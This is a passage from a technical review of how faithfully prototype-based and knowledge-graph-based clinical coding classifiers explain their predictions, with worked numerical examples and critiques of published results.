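The follow-up paper *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to classifiers that measure similarity in other ways. On the bird dataset, explanations for a newly trained ProtoPNet needed 314 prototypes on average, while those for PIP-Net needed 18. The two models had similar accuracy (83.9% and 82.7%). PIP-Net's training pushes most of the weights between prototypes and classes to zero and allows no negative ones, which leaves few undisplayed prototypes that could overturn a prediction. The counts varied widely (standard deviations of 218 and 38), and Soria and colleagues warn that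 raw counts from different designs are not strictly comparable. PIP-Net also lost most of its advantage on the flower dataset, where its smallest explanations averaged 103 prototypes, against 199 for ProtoPNet.

These counts don't apply to text, but the reasoning uses only the activations and the final layer, so it would apply directly to a text classifier that adds up evidence from a thousand prototypes. ProtoPatient avoids the problem because each diagnosis has one prototype, and the distance to it determines the score. The later version has several prototypes per diagnosis but uses only the nearest, so a single distance still determines the score. That distance doesn't show which words produced it.

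### From words to the summary vector

ProtoPatient chooses its highlights with the same attention formula as CAML, so the doubts about attention weights apply here too. The prototype layer adds a complication of its own. Since the attention weights sum to 1, the gap between the summary vector and the prototype is

$$v_\ell - p_\ell = \sum_n \alpha_{\ell,n}\,(h_n - p_\ell)$$

Each passage pulls the summary vector towards itself, and passages on opposite sides of the prototype cancel out. In the invented note, "Struck by car" is at (2, 0), "Unconscious for six minutes" is at (1, 1), and the haemorrhage prototype is halfway between them at (1.5, 0.5). Each passage alone is 0.71 from the prototype and would score 0.33. An equal mixture of the two would land on the prototype and score the maximum of 0.5. The note resembles the prototype because it contains both passages, although neither is especially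 close to it. Highlighting presents the passages as separate reasons and doesn't show that the match depends on their combination.

Deleting one passage at a time, and holding the other vectors fixed, gives the following scores. The full note scores 0.450.

| Passage removed | Its attention weight | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Struck by car | 0.61 | 0.275 |
| Unconscious for six minutes | 0.22 | 0.401 |
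| On warfarin | 0.08 | 0.434 |
| No fever | 0.08 | 0.455 |

Removing "Struck by car" lowers the score from about 0.45 to 0.275, by far the largest fall, so the top highlight is faithful in this example. The new score is just above the 0.269 threshold in the published code, so the system would still assign the haemorrhage diagnosis. "On warfarin" and "No fever" have equal weights and would be highlighted equally brightly, although "On warfarin" supports the diagnosis and "No fever" counts slightly against it. In a real transformer, deleting words would also change the vectors of the remaining words, so these figures only illustrate the last steps of the calculation.

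Two doctors examined ProtoPatient's highlights for van Aken and colleagues. Where they found the highlights only partly or hardly relevant, the highlighted tokens often included stop words or punctuation. This happened mainly with very common diagnoses, such as hypertension and anaemia. Van Aken and colleagues think the attention vector failed to learn relevant words for these diagnoses because notes often omit them and hospitals often don't code them. If so, the highlights may accurately reflect a computation based on poor evidence.

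The punctuation may also carry medical information from the surrounding text, as Wu and colleagues found with stop words in a coding model. Friedrich and colleagues saw the same pattern in the version of Proto-Trex that selects words by attention, and cite earlier research that found punctuation and stop words have unusually context-dependent vectors. If the punctuation does carry this information, the model has good evidence that the display doesn't show. A doctor looking at a highlighted comma can't tell which of the two possibilities is true.

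### ProtoPatient's masking test

Van Aken and colleagues tested the highlights by ranking each note's tokens by importance, masking the top 10%, then the top 20%, and so on up to 100%, and measuring macro AUROC at each step. Because the test takes a lot of computation, they limited it to three diagnoses that are serious in intensive care: sepsis, intracerebral haemorrhage and pneumonia. The score is the area under the resulting curve. A lower area means that performance fell sooner, which they take as a sign of more faithful highlights.

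The ProtoPatient paper compared the model's attention weights with four post-hoc methods: LIME, occlusion (which hides parts of the input and records how the output changes), input-times-gradient, and a second method that traces gradients back to the input. ProtoPatient had the lowest area for all three diagnoses. The paper presents this as proof that ProtoPatient's explanations are more faithful than the post-hoc ones, and attributes the result to the model's design, in which decisions depend directly on the highlighted parts.

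However, Van Aken and colleagues used the four post-hoc methods to explain plain PubMedBERT, with its ordinary scoring layer, and used attention to explain ProtoPatient. Like AOPC, the area depends on the model as well as on the ranking. Label-wise attention may well make ProtoPatient rely on fewer words than PubMedBERT does, and its performance would then fall sooner even if both rankings were equally good.

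The difference between the models could also work against ProtoPatient. Its AUROC before masking was higher on the full set of diagnoses, so it had further to fall. This test doesn't show which effect is larger. Running the four post-hoc methods on ProtoPatient itself would have settled the question. When Edin and colleagues made that kind of comparison on a coding model, attention was not clearly the best method.

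The test also measures something rather different from what the display shows. The admission notes average about 400 words, so the first step masks around 40, while a doctor probably looks at the five or ten brightest words. Most of the area comes from notes with more than half their words masked. AUROC also depends only on how patients rank against each other, so if masking lowered every patient's sepsis score by the same amount, the curve would stay flat even though the masked words had affected each score.

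The result is consistent with ProtoPatient's highlights being faithful, and the words the model attends to most for these diagnoses are sensible, such as "hypotension" for sepsis and "cough" for pneumonia. The result does not show that attention explains ProtoPatient better than a post-hoc method would.

### From the prototype vector to the patient on the screen

ProtoPatient shows a real patient in place of the freely learned prototype vector. By the triangle inequality, a note's distances to the patient and to the prototype differ by at most the distance between the patient and the prototype. Since $\sigma$ changes by at most a quarter of the change in its input, replacing the prototype with the patient changes the score by at most a quarter of that distance.

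In the earlier small example, the displayed patient is 0.20 from the prototype, so replacing the prototype with that patient could change any score by at most 0.05, which makes the patient a reasonable substitute. The invented note, for example, would score 0.40 instead of 0.45. But where haemorrhage patients formed two groups and a single prototype sat halfway between them, the typical patient of either group was 1.06 away, and the error could be as large as 0.27. If the screen showed this distance, a doctor could judge how far to trust the displayed patient as a substitute for the prototype.

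ProtoPNet closes the gap between a prototype and the example shown for it by replacing each prototype with a real training vector. Friedrich and colleagues did this for their sentence-level prototypes and then retrained the final layer. The replacement probably lowered performance. With SBERT, the prototype version scored 80.05% on film reviews, against 84.56% for the same encoder with an ordinary classifier, and 73.19% against 84.40% on toxic comments. They attribute part of the loss to the replacement. They found replacement unsuitable for word-level prototypes because word vectors depend heavily on context, so they show the nearest neighbour as an approximation. The projection formula in *Proto-lm* assigns each prototype the text of its nearest training example but leaves the vector unchanged, which is closer to ProtoPatient's approach than the name "projection" suggests.

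However, replacement would not give each doctor a more relevant comparison. The display would still show the same earlier patient for a 35-year-old struck by a bicycle and an 80-year-old who fell at home. That patient illustrates what the model treats as typical of the diagnosis. A doctor may easily assume that this is the earlier patient most like their own, but the system did not search for that.

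The model never compares the paired phrases in the published example, although the pairing suggests that it does. After training, the model keeps only the prototype vector, so deleting the earlier patient's note from the hospital's files would not change any prediction. The matching phrases may help a doctor understand why two patients resemble each other clinically, but they do not describe the model's computation.

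### Similar to the model, similar to a reader

Even when a prototype is exact and shown with the right record, similarity in the model's internal space can differ from similarity in the text or picture. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in ProtoPNet in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*. They argue that the explanations make sense only if the network represents two image patches as similar exactly when they look similar to a person. They designed one experiment to make the network match patches that look different to a person, and another to make it fail to match patches that look similar.

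The "head on stomach" experiment started with a bird photograph in which the network had correctly matched the bird's head with a prototype of a head. The researchers then searched for a small change to the pixels that would move the match elsewhere. They limited the change in each colour value to 8 on a scale of 255, which is too small for people to see. In their example, the network then matched the head prototype with the bird's stomach, at a higher similarity than before. The network still classified the altered photographs they showed correctly, so nobody could tell from the predictions that the explanation no longer made sense.

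In the other experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a network on pictures of 200 bird species, after compressing the pictures of 100 of them as low-quality JPEG files, which leaves nearly invisible traces. For compressed test pictures of those 100 species, the network computed strong similarities to sensible prototypes. When they supplied the uncompressed originals instead, the similarities dropped significantly and accuracy fell too, because the network had partly learned to recognise compression. Its explanation showed only a patch of the bird next to a patch of another bird, which could not have alerted a user to the role of compression.

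The compression result applies to clinical text more readily than the crafted noise does. Words are discrete, so nobody can change a note by an invisible amount, and an attack on hospital notes is unlikely. But templates, habitual abbreviations and stock phrases differ between departments and can act like compression traces. If one trauma team always writes "No fever", two of its patients may have similar summary vectors partly because the same people wrote the notes. The display would then pair two accident victims, and the doctor would attribute the similarity to the accidents. Encoders that mix context into every token make this harder to detect, because the vector for "Struck by car" may itself contain traces of the writing style.

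Hoffmann and colleagues don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful, and they found that training on altered images made ProtoPNet more robust but somewhat less accurate. They expect the problem to be more serious in medicine than with birds, because anyone can tell a bird's stomach from its head, but few people could spot the equivalent mistake in a medical image.

*This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) surveys 53 papers on classifiers that use prototypical parts. It finds that a similarity score doesn't show whether a match is based on colour, shape or texture, and gives an example in which a network assigned similarities of 0.960 to 0.993 to prototypes that look quite different to people. It also reports that retraining the same design can produce different prototypes. Only two of the 53 papers were about text, against 42 about images, so there is far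 less evidence about how often such mismatches occur in language.

Elhadri and colleagues discuss a remedy that would suit clinical notes well, in which researchers change a single property of the input, such as the colour of a bird, and check whether the prototype still matches. For notes, they could replace "warfarin" with the name of another drug that slows clotting, or rewrite "No fever" in another team's style, and measure the change in the note's distance from the prototype. If changing the drug's name altered the distance more than removing the accident did, the model's measure of similarity to a typical haemorrhage patient would differ from a doctor's judgement.

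### When the prototypes belong to a second model

ProtoSurE, a 2025 system, trains a prototype classifier as a surrogate that imitates a large language model's classifications, and presents the surrogate's sentence prototypes as explanations of the language model's decisions. These explanations are post hoc, even though the surrogate itself is interpretable by design.

The links examined above would then all be within the surrogate. Its distances could determine its scores exactly, and removing one of its prototypes could drastically change its predictions, without affecting the language model. Agreement between the two models' outputs wouldn't show that their computations match either, because, as Rudin argued with COMPAS, two models can reach the same answers from different inputs. For example, if "On warfarin" and "Struck by car" usually occurred together, a language model might predict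 a haemorrhage from the first phrase, while a surrogate that agreed with it on every patient might use the second.

A hospital that uses a language model through a supplier's interface may have no access to the model's internal vectors, so a surrogate may be one of the few ways to get example-based explanations. Testing the surrogate requires running the language model again on the note without the passages the surrogate relied on, and checking whether the language model's answer changes.

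## Classifiers that use a knowledge graph

Prototypes can't make up for a lack of patients in the training data, but textbooks and medical databases describe even very rare diseases. A knowledge graph supplies such facts as triples, each with two nodes and a named link, like (insulin, treats, diabetes).

A classifier that compares labels with a note can use a knowledge graph to represent either one. A code graph contains the labels and is the same for every patient, so it changes what the model looks for in a note. A patient graph is built from one patient's notes and changes how the model represents them. The choice of graph also limits what the system can show its user. A code graph can supply general facts about a disease, while a patient graph contains statements about the patient that the user can check against the record.

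### G_Coder: medical facts in the label vectors

CAML learns its label vectors from coded notes alone. Teng, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes With Knowledge Graphs*, instead compute them from a code graph. Their model, G_Coder, assigns the 50 most common ICD-9 codes in MIMIC-III:

1. The researchers use the description of each code as a search term in Freebase, a public database of structured facts drawn largely from Wikipedia. The results form a graph with five classes of node: disease, symptom, medicine, surgery and examination. It has 1,560 nodes and more than 20,000 relationships, such as "medicine treats disease".
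2. An algorithm called SDNE (Structural Deep Network Embedding) turns each node into a vector of 128 numbers.
3. A learned linear layer converts the vector $y_\ell$ of each code's node into a label vector, $u_\ell = W_g\, y_\ell + b$.
4. Convolutional filters that span four, five and six words encode the first 1,800 tokens of the discharge summary.
5. Label-wise attention compares each label vector with the text vectors, and a final layer computes the scores.

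Steps 4 and 5 closely resemble CAML, so the graph's contribution depends on steps 2 and 3. SDNE has two aims. The first is to give linked nodes similar vectors, by minimising

$$L_1 = \sum_{i,j} s_{ij}\, \lVert r_i - r_j \rVert_2^2$$

where $r_i$ is the vector of node $i$ and $s_{ij}$ is zero if no link joins $i$ and $j$. The second is to make each vector good enough to reconstruct the node's list of neighbours. Nodes with similar neighbours then get similar vectors even if they have no direct link. Bleeding inside the brain and bleeding on its surface share symptoms, scans and operations, for example, so their vectors should end up close together. The classifier would then start out looking for similar words for both.

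The names of the relations do not appear in these formulas. "Medicine treats disease" and "disease manifests as symptom" both count simply as links.

From the graph, the classifier receives only the vectors of the code nodes, which total 50 × 128 = 6,400 numbers. The symptom and drug nodes affect the classifier only by helping to shape these vectors. G_Coder never links the word "warfarin" in a note to a node for warfarin.

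The graph also probably doesn't rule out any set of label vectors. If the 50 code vectors are linearly independent, which is likely with 128 numbers each, some matrix $W_g$ can turn them into any 50 label vectors. The graph can still influence which label vectors training finds.

Teng and colleagues also train on distorted copies of the notes to make the model less sensitive to differences in doctors' writing styles. They use a simpler, one-step version of the projected gradient descent that Edin and colleagues later tried. This method shifts the word vectors, which only loosely imitates a different writing style.

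### How much the graph adds, and what the coder sees

G_Coder reached a micro-F1 of 0.692, which Teng and colleagues compare with 0.614 for CAML and 0.673 for MultiResCNN, a later convolutional model. The comparison with CAML is probably unfair because G_Coder trained on 43,000 discharge summaries, while the CAML figures match those other papers report for the standard 50-code dataset, which has only 8,067 training summaries.

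The better evidence is a version of G_Coder that used random label vectors instead of the graph's and scored 0.670. The graph therefore seems to add about two points. Adding the graph to a simpler convolutional model raised micro-F1 from 0.625 to 0.651, but the share of correct codes among the top five stayed at 62%. Random vectors are a weak comparison, though, because vectors built from the wording of the code descriptions might have helped as much, without any medical relationships.

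Common codes are also an odd choice for testing a knowledge graph, since they have plenty of training examples. Teng and colleagues name poor performance on infrequent codes as the main limitation of their work.

For each code, G_Coder shows the five words with the highest attention. For acute renal failure, it highlighted "with acute renal failure secondary", which a coder could use directly. For coronary atherosclerosis (narrowed heart arteries), it highlighted "was profoundly hypoxic and acidotic", which means the patient had too little oxygen and too much acid in the blood but doesn't document a narrowed artery. A path through the graph might have explained any connection, but G_Coder can't display paths because SDNE has already compressed all the links into the code's 128 numbers.

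Human coders judged 100 of these segments from one randomly chosen record. They accepted 10 of the 16 segments with an attention weight of at least 0.8 (62.5%) and 60 of the other 84 (71.4%). The first group is too small for the difference to mean much, but there is no sign that a higher weight makes a citation more reliable. The coders did not judge segments from the version without the graph, so it is unclear whether the graph improved the citations.

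Teng and colleagues remove stop words before training. If their list includes "no", the invented note's "No fever" becomes "fever".

### Graph convolution over the codes

SDNE compresses the graph in a separate step. Many later systems instead use graph convolution, which trains as part of the classifier. Each layer replaces a node's vector with a mixture of its neighbours' vectors and usually its own. After two layers, information from a node has reached its neighbours' neighbours.

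Xie, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *EHR Coding with Multi-scale Feature Attention and Structured Knowledge Graph Propagation*, applied graph convolution to the hierarchy of ICD codes. In ICD-9, for example, acute laryngitis (464.0) is the parent of two more specific codes, for laryngitis without airway obstruction (464.00) and with it (464.01). For a code with few training cases, the model can use information from the code's parent and, through the parent, from its siblings.

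However, sibling codes often exclude each other. *HyperCore* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) points out that the same patient is unlikely to have laryngitis both with and without obstruction. Mixing the vectors of such codes makes them more alike, so the model could find them harder to distinguish.

Cao and colleagues therefore represent the hierarchy by placing the codes in hyperbolic space instead. This is a curved space with much more room near its edge than at its centre, which suits a branching tree. General codes are near the centre and specific ones near the edge. On a scale from 0 at the centre to 1 at the edge, diseases of the respiratory system are at 0.455, influenza at 0.568, and "influenza with other manifestations" at 0.928. HyperCore also maps the note into this space and uses its distance from each code as part of the score.

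HyperCore uses graph convolution for a different kind of knowledge, namely which codes tend to occur together. Its co-occurrence graph links two codes if the same training record contains both, and the weight of the link is the number of such records. Each code starts with the average of the word vectors in its description. The update is

$$H^{(l+1)} = \rho\big(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\, \tilde{A}\, \tilde{D}^{-1/2}\, H^{(l)}\, W^{(l)}\big), \qquad \tilde{A} = A + I$$

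The rows of $H^{(l)}$ are the code vectors at layer $l$, and $A$ is the table of link weights. Adding the identity matrix $I$ links each code to itself, so it keeps some of its own vector. The diagonal matrix $\tilde{D}$ contains the total link weight of each code, and dividing by it stops common codes from producing very large values. $W^{(l)}$ is a learned matrix and $\rho$ is a simple nonlinear function.

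The link from a code to itself may be too weak, because it adds a weight of only 1, while two common codes can occur together in thousands of records. Unless the table also counts each code with itself, a common code would lose almost all of its own description in one step. HyperCore partly avoids this problem by running label-wise attention twice, once with the original code vectors and once with the mixed ones.

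On the 50 most common codes, micro-F1 was 0.663 with both additions, 0.637 without the co-occurrence graph, and 0.626 without either. On all 8,921 codes, the corresponding figures were 0.551, 0.541 and 0.531. The gains are modest but probably real, since the main results are averages of ten runs that barely differed. Macro-F1 over all codes was only 0.090.

Cao and colleagues give an example of a prediction they credit to the graph. An 87-year-old man had severe chest tightness and respiratory failure, and the hospital's codes for him included acidosis (too much acid in the blood). The note contained no obvious clue to acidosis. A model with attention but no graph missed it and assigned two further respiratory-failure codes that contradicted the correct one. HyperCore predicted acidosis because its code often occurs with the code for acute respiratory failure, one of the main causes of acidosis.

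The system then has very little text to cite for acidosis. Graph convolution has mixed the vector for respiratory failure into the vector for acidosis, so the attention for acidosis probably falls on the words "respiratory failure". A doctor might accept that as a reason to order a blood test, but a coder could not use it to bill for acidosis. Showing the underlying statistic, such as the share of training patients with respiratory failure who also had acidosis, would be more informative. HyperCore's table of link weights contains most of the data needed to compute it.

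### Knowledge from Wikipedia articles

Some systems take outside knowledge from text instead of a graph. In *Improving Medical Code Prediction from Clinical Text via Incorporating Online Knowledge Sources*, Bai and Vucetic (2019) match each note with the Wikipedia articles on the candidate codes. The weights of their model, KSI, show which words in the articles were useful. The method helped most with rare codes.

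Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Novel Framework Based on Medical Concept Driven Attention*, object that KSI can't locate the evidence in the note. Their alternative uses 100 "medical concepts", but these are not entities in a graph. Each is a topic, a group of words that tend to appear in the same documents, which a standard statistical method (latent Dirichlet allocation) found in the notes and articles. The attention weights for label $\ell$ are

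$$\alpha_\ell = \operatorname{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{100} m_k\, p_k\, w_{\ell k}\Big)$$

Here $m_k$ lists how well each word of the note matches topic $k$, $p_k$ is the share of the note devoted to that topic, and $w_{\ell k}$ is the topic's share of the Wikipedia article about label $\ell$. A second set of weights leaves out $p_k$ and replaces $w_{\ell k}$ with a learned table initialized with the same values.

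Suppose a bleeding topic makes up 0.4 of the invented note and 0.5 of the article on intracerebral haemorrhage, while an infection topic makes up 0.1 of the note and 0.02 of the article. If "warfarin" matches the bleeding topic with a strength of 3, that topic adds 3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6 to the word's total before the softmax. If "fever" matches the infection topic with the same strength, that topic adds only 3 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.006 to the total for "fever".

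These totals are sums over topics, so a system could show a coder both the highlighted word and the topic that raised its weight. But the topic would only be a list of associated words, so the coder couldn't learn from it whether warfarin treats a haemorrhage or makes it worse.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 344 three-digit codes that have a Wikipedia article. When they added the method to LAAT, whose attention formula PLM-ICD adopted, average AUROC rose by 5.1% for codes with at most ten occurrences and by 2.1% for those with 11 to 50. The 80 codes in the first group make up 0.1% of all code occurrences, so the 5.1% figure is based on very few patients, although outside knowledge ought to help this group most.

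### A shared graph and a patient's own findings

GMAN, from researchers at Baidu, uses a graph that is intermediate between the code graph and the patient graph. In *The Graph-based Mutual Attentive Network for Automatic Diagnosis*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues connect diseases to each other through the ICD-10 hierarchy and to findings (symptoms and signs). A named-entity recogniser, a program that marks medical terms in text, extracts the findings from hospital records and labels each as affirmed or denied. Only affirmed findings enter the graph, so "No fever" in the record of a patient with a haemorrhage would not link fever to haemorrhage.

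Yuan and colleagues call the links between diseases and findings causal, but they come from counting. The weight of the link from disease $i$ to finding $j$ is

$$A_{ij} = n(f_j \mid d_i)\, \log\frac{N}{1 + n(d_i)}$$

where $n(f_j \mid d_i)$ is the number of times the finding appears in records with that main diagnosis, $n(d_i)$ is the number of such records, and $N$ is the number of all records. They then divide each weight by the disease's total and keep its five strongest links.

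The logarithm is the same for every finding of a given disease, so it cancels in the division, leaving the finding's share of all the findings recorded with the disease. The formula does not reduce the weight of findings that accompany almost every disease, such as pain, so these may fill some of the five places.

Five links per disease is also very few. In the 50-code version of MIMIC-III, the recogniser found 77,949 different findings, but at most 250 of them can have a link. Some of the others are variants of the same phrase, and merging such variants was one of the things Yuan and colleagues wanted the graph to do.

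For a new patient, the recogniser extracts the findings from the note, and GMAN takes their vectors from the shared graph after graph convolution. GMAN then uses the text to give each finding an attention weight, and the weighted findings help set the attention weight of each phrase in the text. The user can therefore see which findings and which words received the most attention. In a published example of haemorrhagic cerebral infarction (a stroke with bleeding), the highlighted findings include decreased muscle tone and cerebral haemorrhage, and the highlighted words include "right limb weakness".

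The model uses the same attention weights for every label. This suits the Chinese records, where it predicts a single main diagnosis. On MIMIC-III, where a patient has several codes, every code would get the same highlights.

The graph helped most in neurology, where 79.81% of GMAN's top predictions were correct, compared with 69.31% for the best earlier model. Graph convolution without the mutual attention reached 77.32%. GMAN's lead was 2.4 points in cardiology. On MIMIC-III, it led by 1.6 points, measured by the share of the top five predicted codes that were correct. According to Yuan and colleagues, hundreds of primary-care facilities in China use the system.

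### A separate graph for each patient

*Structured Information Matters* (2025) describes a system that builds a new graph from each discharge summary and adds it to PLM-ICD. Commercial extraction software finds the entities and the relations between them, and each pair becomes a triple such as (lisinopril, drug-strength, 40mg). Five extraction models cover five kinds of relation:

- clinical links between problems, tests and treatments
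- the order of events in time
- drugs and their doses
- problems and body parts
- body parts and directions, such as left or right

The average graph has 183 nodes of about two tokens each. The largest has 903, and some summaries yield no graph at all.

PLM-ICD encodes the text as usual. In parallel, a graph convolution encodes the nodes:

$$H_g = f(D^{-1} A X W)$$

The rows of $X$ are the initial node vectors, which come from a general-purpose language model. The matrix $A$ records which nodes are linked. Dividing by $D$, the number of links, turns the sum over a node's neighbours into an average. $W$ is a learned matrix and $f$ is a nonlinear function.

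Label-wise attention then runs separately over the words and the nodes. For each label it produces two summary vectors, $z_{\text{text}}$ and $z_{\text{graph}}$, which the model joins end to end and multiplies by a scoring vector. The expression inside $\sigma$ is therefore a sum of two parts:

$$\beta_{\text{text}}^{\top} z_{\text{text}} + \beta_{\text{graph}}^{\top} z_{\text{graph}}$$

The system could show how much of the score came from the graph, then the highest-weighted nodes with their links, which would be more informative than one set of highlights. The graph's share matters because the node weights add up to 1 for every label, even if the graph contributes almost nothing to the score. The published examples highlight passages of text instead.

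The convolution does not use the names of the relations. The extraction software distinguishes a treatment that improves a problem from one that causes or worsens it, but the graph represents all three relations with the same link. The distinction is essential for a patient on warfarin with a suspected haemorrhage. The researchers list its loss among the limitations and plan to include the meaning of the links in future work.

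### One update by hand

The invented note could produce a graph with four nodes. The car hit the patient before he lost consciousness, and he was already taking warfarin at the time:

```
warfarin --overlap-- struck by car --before-- unconscious --overlap-- six minutes
```

"No fever" has no relation to anything else in the note. Because the graph consists of triples, it gets no node.

Suppose that the nodes start with the vectors (0, 1) for "warfarin", (2, 0) for "struck by car", (1, 1) for "unconscious" and (0, 0) for "six minutes". To keep the arithmetic simple, let $W$ leave vectors unchanged and let $f$ leave positive numbers unchanged. "Struck by car" has two neighbours, "warfarin" and "unconscious". Its new vector is their average:

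$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0, 1) + (1, 1)\big] = (0.5,\ 1)$$

The average leaves out the node's own vector, (2, 0), because the published formula doesn't link a node to itself. The usual version of this network adds that link, so the software may too. If it does, the average is over three vectors and equals (1, 0.67).

| Node | Before | After, without own vector | After, with own vector |
|---|---|---|---|
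| Warfarin | (0, 1) | (2, 0) | (1, 0.5) |
| Struck by car | (2, 0) | (0.5, 1) | (1, 0.67) |
| Unconscious | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0.33) |
| Six minutes | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Without self-links, "warfarin" ends up with the same vector that "struck by car" had at the start. The label vector (1, 0) from the earlier attention example would then give "warfarin" the highest weight of the four nodes. A display would highlight the drug, although the information came from the accident. Self-links reduce this mixing but don't remove it.

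### Accuracy with the patient graph

The table compares the system with its baseline and with 2Stage, a model that uses the code hierarchy to predict in two steps. The last row gives the original PLM-ICD results from Huang and colleagues. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Macro-F1, all codes | Micro-F1, all codes | Macro-F1, top 50 | Micro-F1, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD, retrained | 9.69 | 59.06 | 64.61 | 70.33 |
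| PLM-ICD with patient graph | 11.05 | 59.72 | 67.81 | 71.63 |
| 2Stage | 10.5 | 58.4 | 68.93 | 71.83 |
| PLM-ICD, original | 10.4 | 59.8 | – | – |

The patient graph raised macro-F1 by 1.36 points on all codes and by 3.20 points on the top 50. But the researchers had limited hardware and didn't train the baseline, PLM-ICD, with its best settings. Compared with the original figures for PLM-ICD, the graph system's lead in macro-F1 on all codes is only about 0.65 points, and it has no lead in micro-F1. The graph system used the same restricted settings, so it might also have done better with more hardware.

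A few codes may account for much of the gain on the top 50. The retrained PLM-ICD failed completely on two of the 50 codes, unspecified anaemia and personal history of tobacco use, and the graph system did not. Improving from 0 to 60% on those two would add 2.4 points to macro-F1. The graph system also did better on other codes, 37 of the 50 in all. But a complete failure on a condition as common as anaemia suggests that something went wrong in training the baseline.

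The researchers also tried more than a dozen combinations of layers and sizes for the graph network. Macro-F1 on all codes ranged from 10.23 to 11.05, and the main result is the highest score. Even the lowest score beat the retrained baseline, which is the best evidence that the graph helps at all.

The researchers removed one kind of node or link at a time to find out which parts of the graph matter. Without the nodes for medical problems, macro-F1 on all codes fell from 11.05 to 9.77, almost back to the baseline. This makes sense because most ICD codes name a medical problem. But an unconnected list of the problem phrases that the extraction software found might have improved the score just as much. Removing a node also removes its links, so this experiment can't separate the effect of the phrases from the effect of the links.

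The smaller differences are hard to interpret because the published settings list only one random seed, so variation between training runs could explain them. For example, links between body parts and problems make up less than 2% of the extracted triples, yet removing them lowered performance by 0.67 points, compared with 0.29 for removing every treatment.

### The claim that the graph keeps 90% of the information

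*Structured Information Matters* also reports that the graphs contain 23% of the original text but retain 90% of its information. The measure is Shannon entropy:

$$H = -\sum_x P(x) \log_2 P(x)$$

Here $P(x)$ is the word $x$'s share of the text. The average was 8.33 bits for the discharge summaries and 7.48 bits, or about 90% of that, for the graphs written out as text.

This entropy measures how varied a text's vocabulary is. It depends only on how often each word occurs, not on what the words are or whether both texts express the same facts. The invented note has 11 different words, each used once, so its entropy is $\log_2 11$, or 3.46 bits. Any other 11 different words, each used once, would have the same entropy and so would count as retaining 100% of the information. Removing "struck", "unconscious" and "warfarin" leaves eight words, with an entropy of 3 bits. By this measure the shortened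 note retains 87% of the information, although nobody could suspect a haemorrhage from it.

The logarithm also makes losses look small. A text with an entropy of 8.33 bits is as varied as one of 322 equally common words, and 7.48 bits corresponds to about 178. On that scale, the graph keeps 55% of the variety. The measure also has little to do with medical content. When the researchers removed every medical problem from the graphs, the "retained information" was still 82%, but almost all of the gain in macro-F1 disappeared.

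A better test would be to give coders only the graph and count how many of the patient's codes they could still assign. A similar test for the classifier would be to have it predict the codes from the graph without the text.

### Patient graphs in 2026

Newer work on patient graphs has moved towards other tasks. *A Multi-scale Graph Representation Learning Model Based on Electronic Health Records* (Fan, Ban and Zhang, 2026) predicts which intensive-care patients in MIMIC-III will die in hospital. The system combines a graph that links patients to each other and a hypergraph built from words, notes and categories. A single link in a hypergraph can join more than two nodes. The links between patients could in principle support explanations like ProtoPatient's.

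In *Clinical Graph-JEPA*, Yadav, Prabhath and colleagues (2026) focus on the quality of the graph, warning that extraction errors, missing relations and unclear timing can carry over into any system that uses it. Their method builds one graph for each admission in MIMIC-IV, mainly from structured records instead of free text, and uses fixed rules to score the evidence for each relation. Users could see these scores next to the relations and decide which ones to check.

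A second model then learns to fill in missing relations. To test it, Yadav and colleagues hide known relations and measure how highly the model ranks them among the alternatives. This test shows whether a relation fits the rest of the graph, not whether it is true of the patient. If the extraction step made the same mistake in thousands of admissions, the model would learn to predict that mistake and score well for it.

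## Whether knowledge-graph explanations match the model's computation

A relation in a knowledge graph can be medically correct and still have no effect on a classifier's score. Suppose a system gives the invented note a high score for intracerebral haemorrhage and shows the relation (warfarin, raises risk of, bleeding) as a reason. If the explanation is faithful, changing that relation should change the score. If the classifier benefits from the medical knowledge in the graph, rather than just from having a graph, it should perform worse when the graph's links are scrambled so that they join the wrong nodes.

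### Changing one relation

A relation consists of two nodes and a name. Researchers can delete it, rename it, or attach it to a different node. Changing a relation's name from "treats" to "causes" would not change any score in G_Coder or the patient-graph system of *Structured Information Matters*, because both record only that a link exists. If either system displayed the name as part of its explanation, that part would be unfaithful.

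Deleting a link can change the score in these systems. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models*, define faithfulness by how well an explanation predicts such changes. Their measure of *un*faithfulness is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\,[p(G) - p(G')] - [F(G) - F(G')]\,\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $G$ is the graph, $G'$ is a randomly altered copy, $F$ is the model's output, and $p$ is the simpler function that replaces $F$ in the explanation. If the explanation implies that deleting a link will lower the score by 0.20, but the deletion lowers it by only 0.05, the squared error for that deletion is 0.0225.

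They also prove that a graph network with more than one convolution layer doesn't respond linearly to changes in its links, even small ones. A single importance number for each link can therefore mislead. In the invented note's graph, information about warfarin reaches "unconscious" through "struck by car", which takes two links and two layers. The strength of that contribution depends on the product of the two link weights. If both are 1, the product is 1, and deleting either link reduces it to 0. Each link seems responsible for the whole contribution, but deleting both removes no more than deleting one. The patient-graph system used two layers for its main result on the 50 most common codes, so this problem applies to it.

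Other methods explain a prediction by displaying a small part of the graph. Wang, Yao and colleagues point out that one popular method, GNNExplainer, searches for the part that gives the predicted label the highest probability, regardless of the probability the full graph gave it. If the full graph gave 0.60 and the displayed part gives 0.95, the displayed part probably leaves out the evidence against the label.

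### Scrambling the whole graph

A scrambled graph should differ from the true one only in its medical content. If it also had fewer links, the missing links could explain a drop in accuracy. *The Mechanism Matters* (2026), on knowledge graphs in reinforcement learning, describes a suitable method that repeatedly picks two links and swaps their end nodes, making ten swaps for every link in the graph. For example, (warfarin, treats, atrial fibrillation) and (insulin, treats, diabetes) become (warfarin, treats, diabetes) and (insulin, treats, atrial fibrillation). Every node keeps the same number of links and the relation names stay in place, but the facts are wrong.

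Researchers also have to choose whether to retrain the model after scrambling its graph. Scrambling the graph without retraining shows whether the model relies on it, although the model's score may fall partly because the new graph is unfamiliar. Training a new model on the scrambled graph shows whether true facts are more useful than false ones.

### Raman and colleagues' altered graphs

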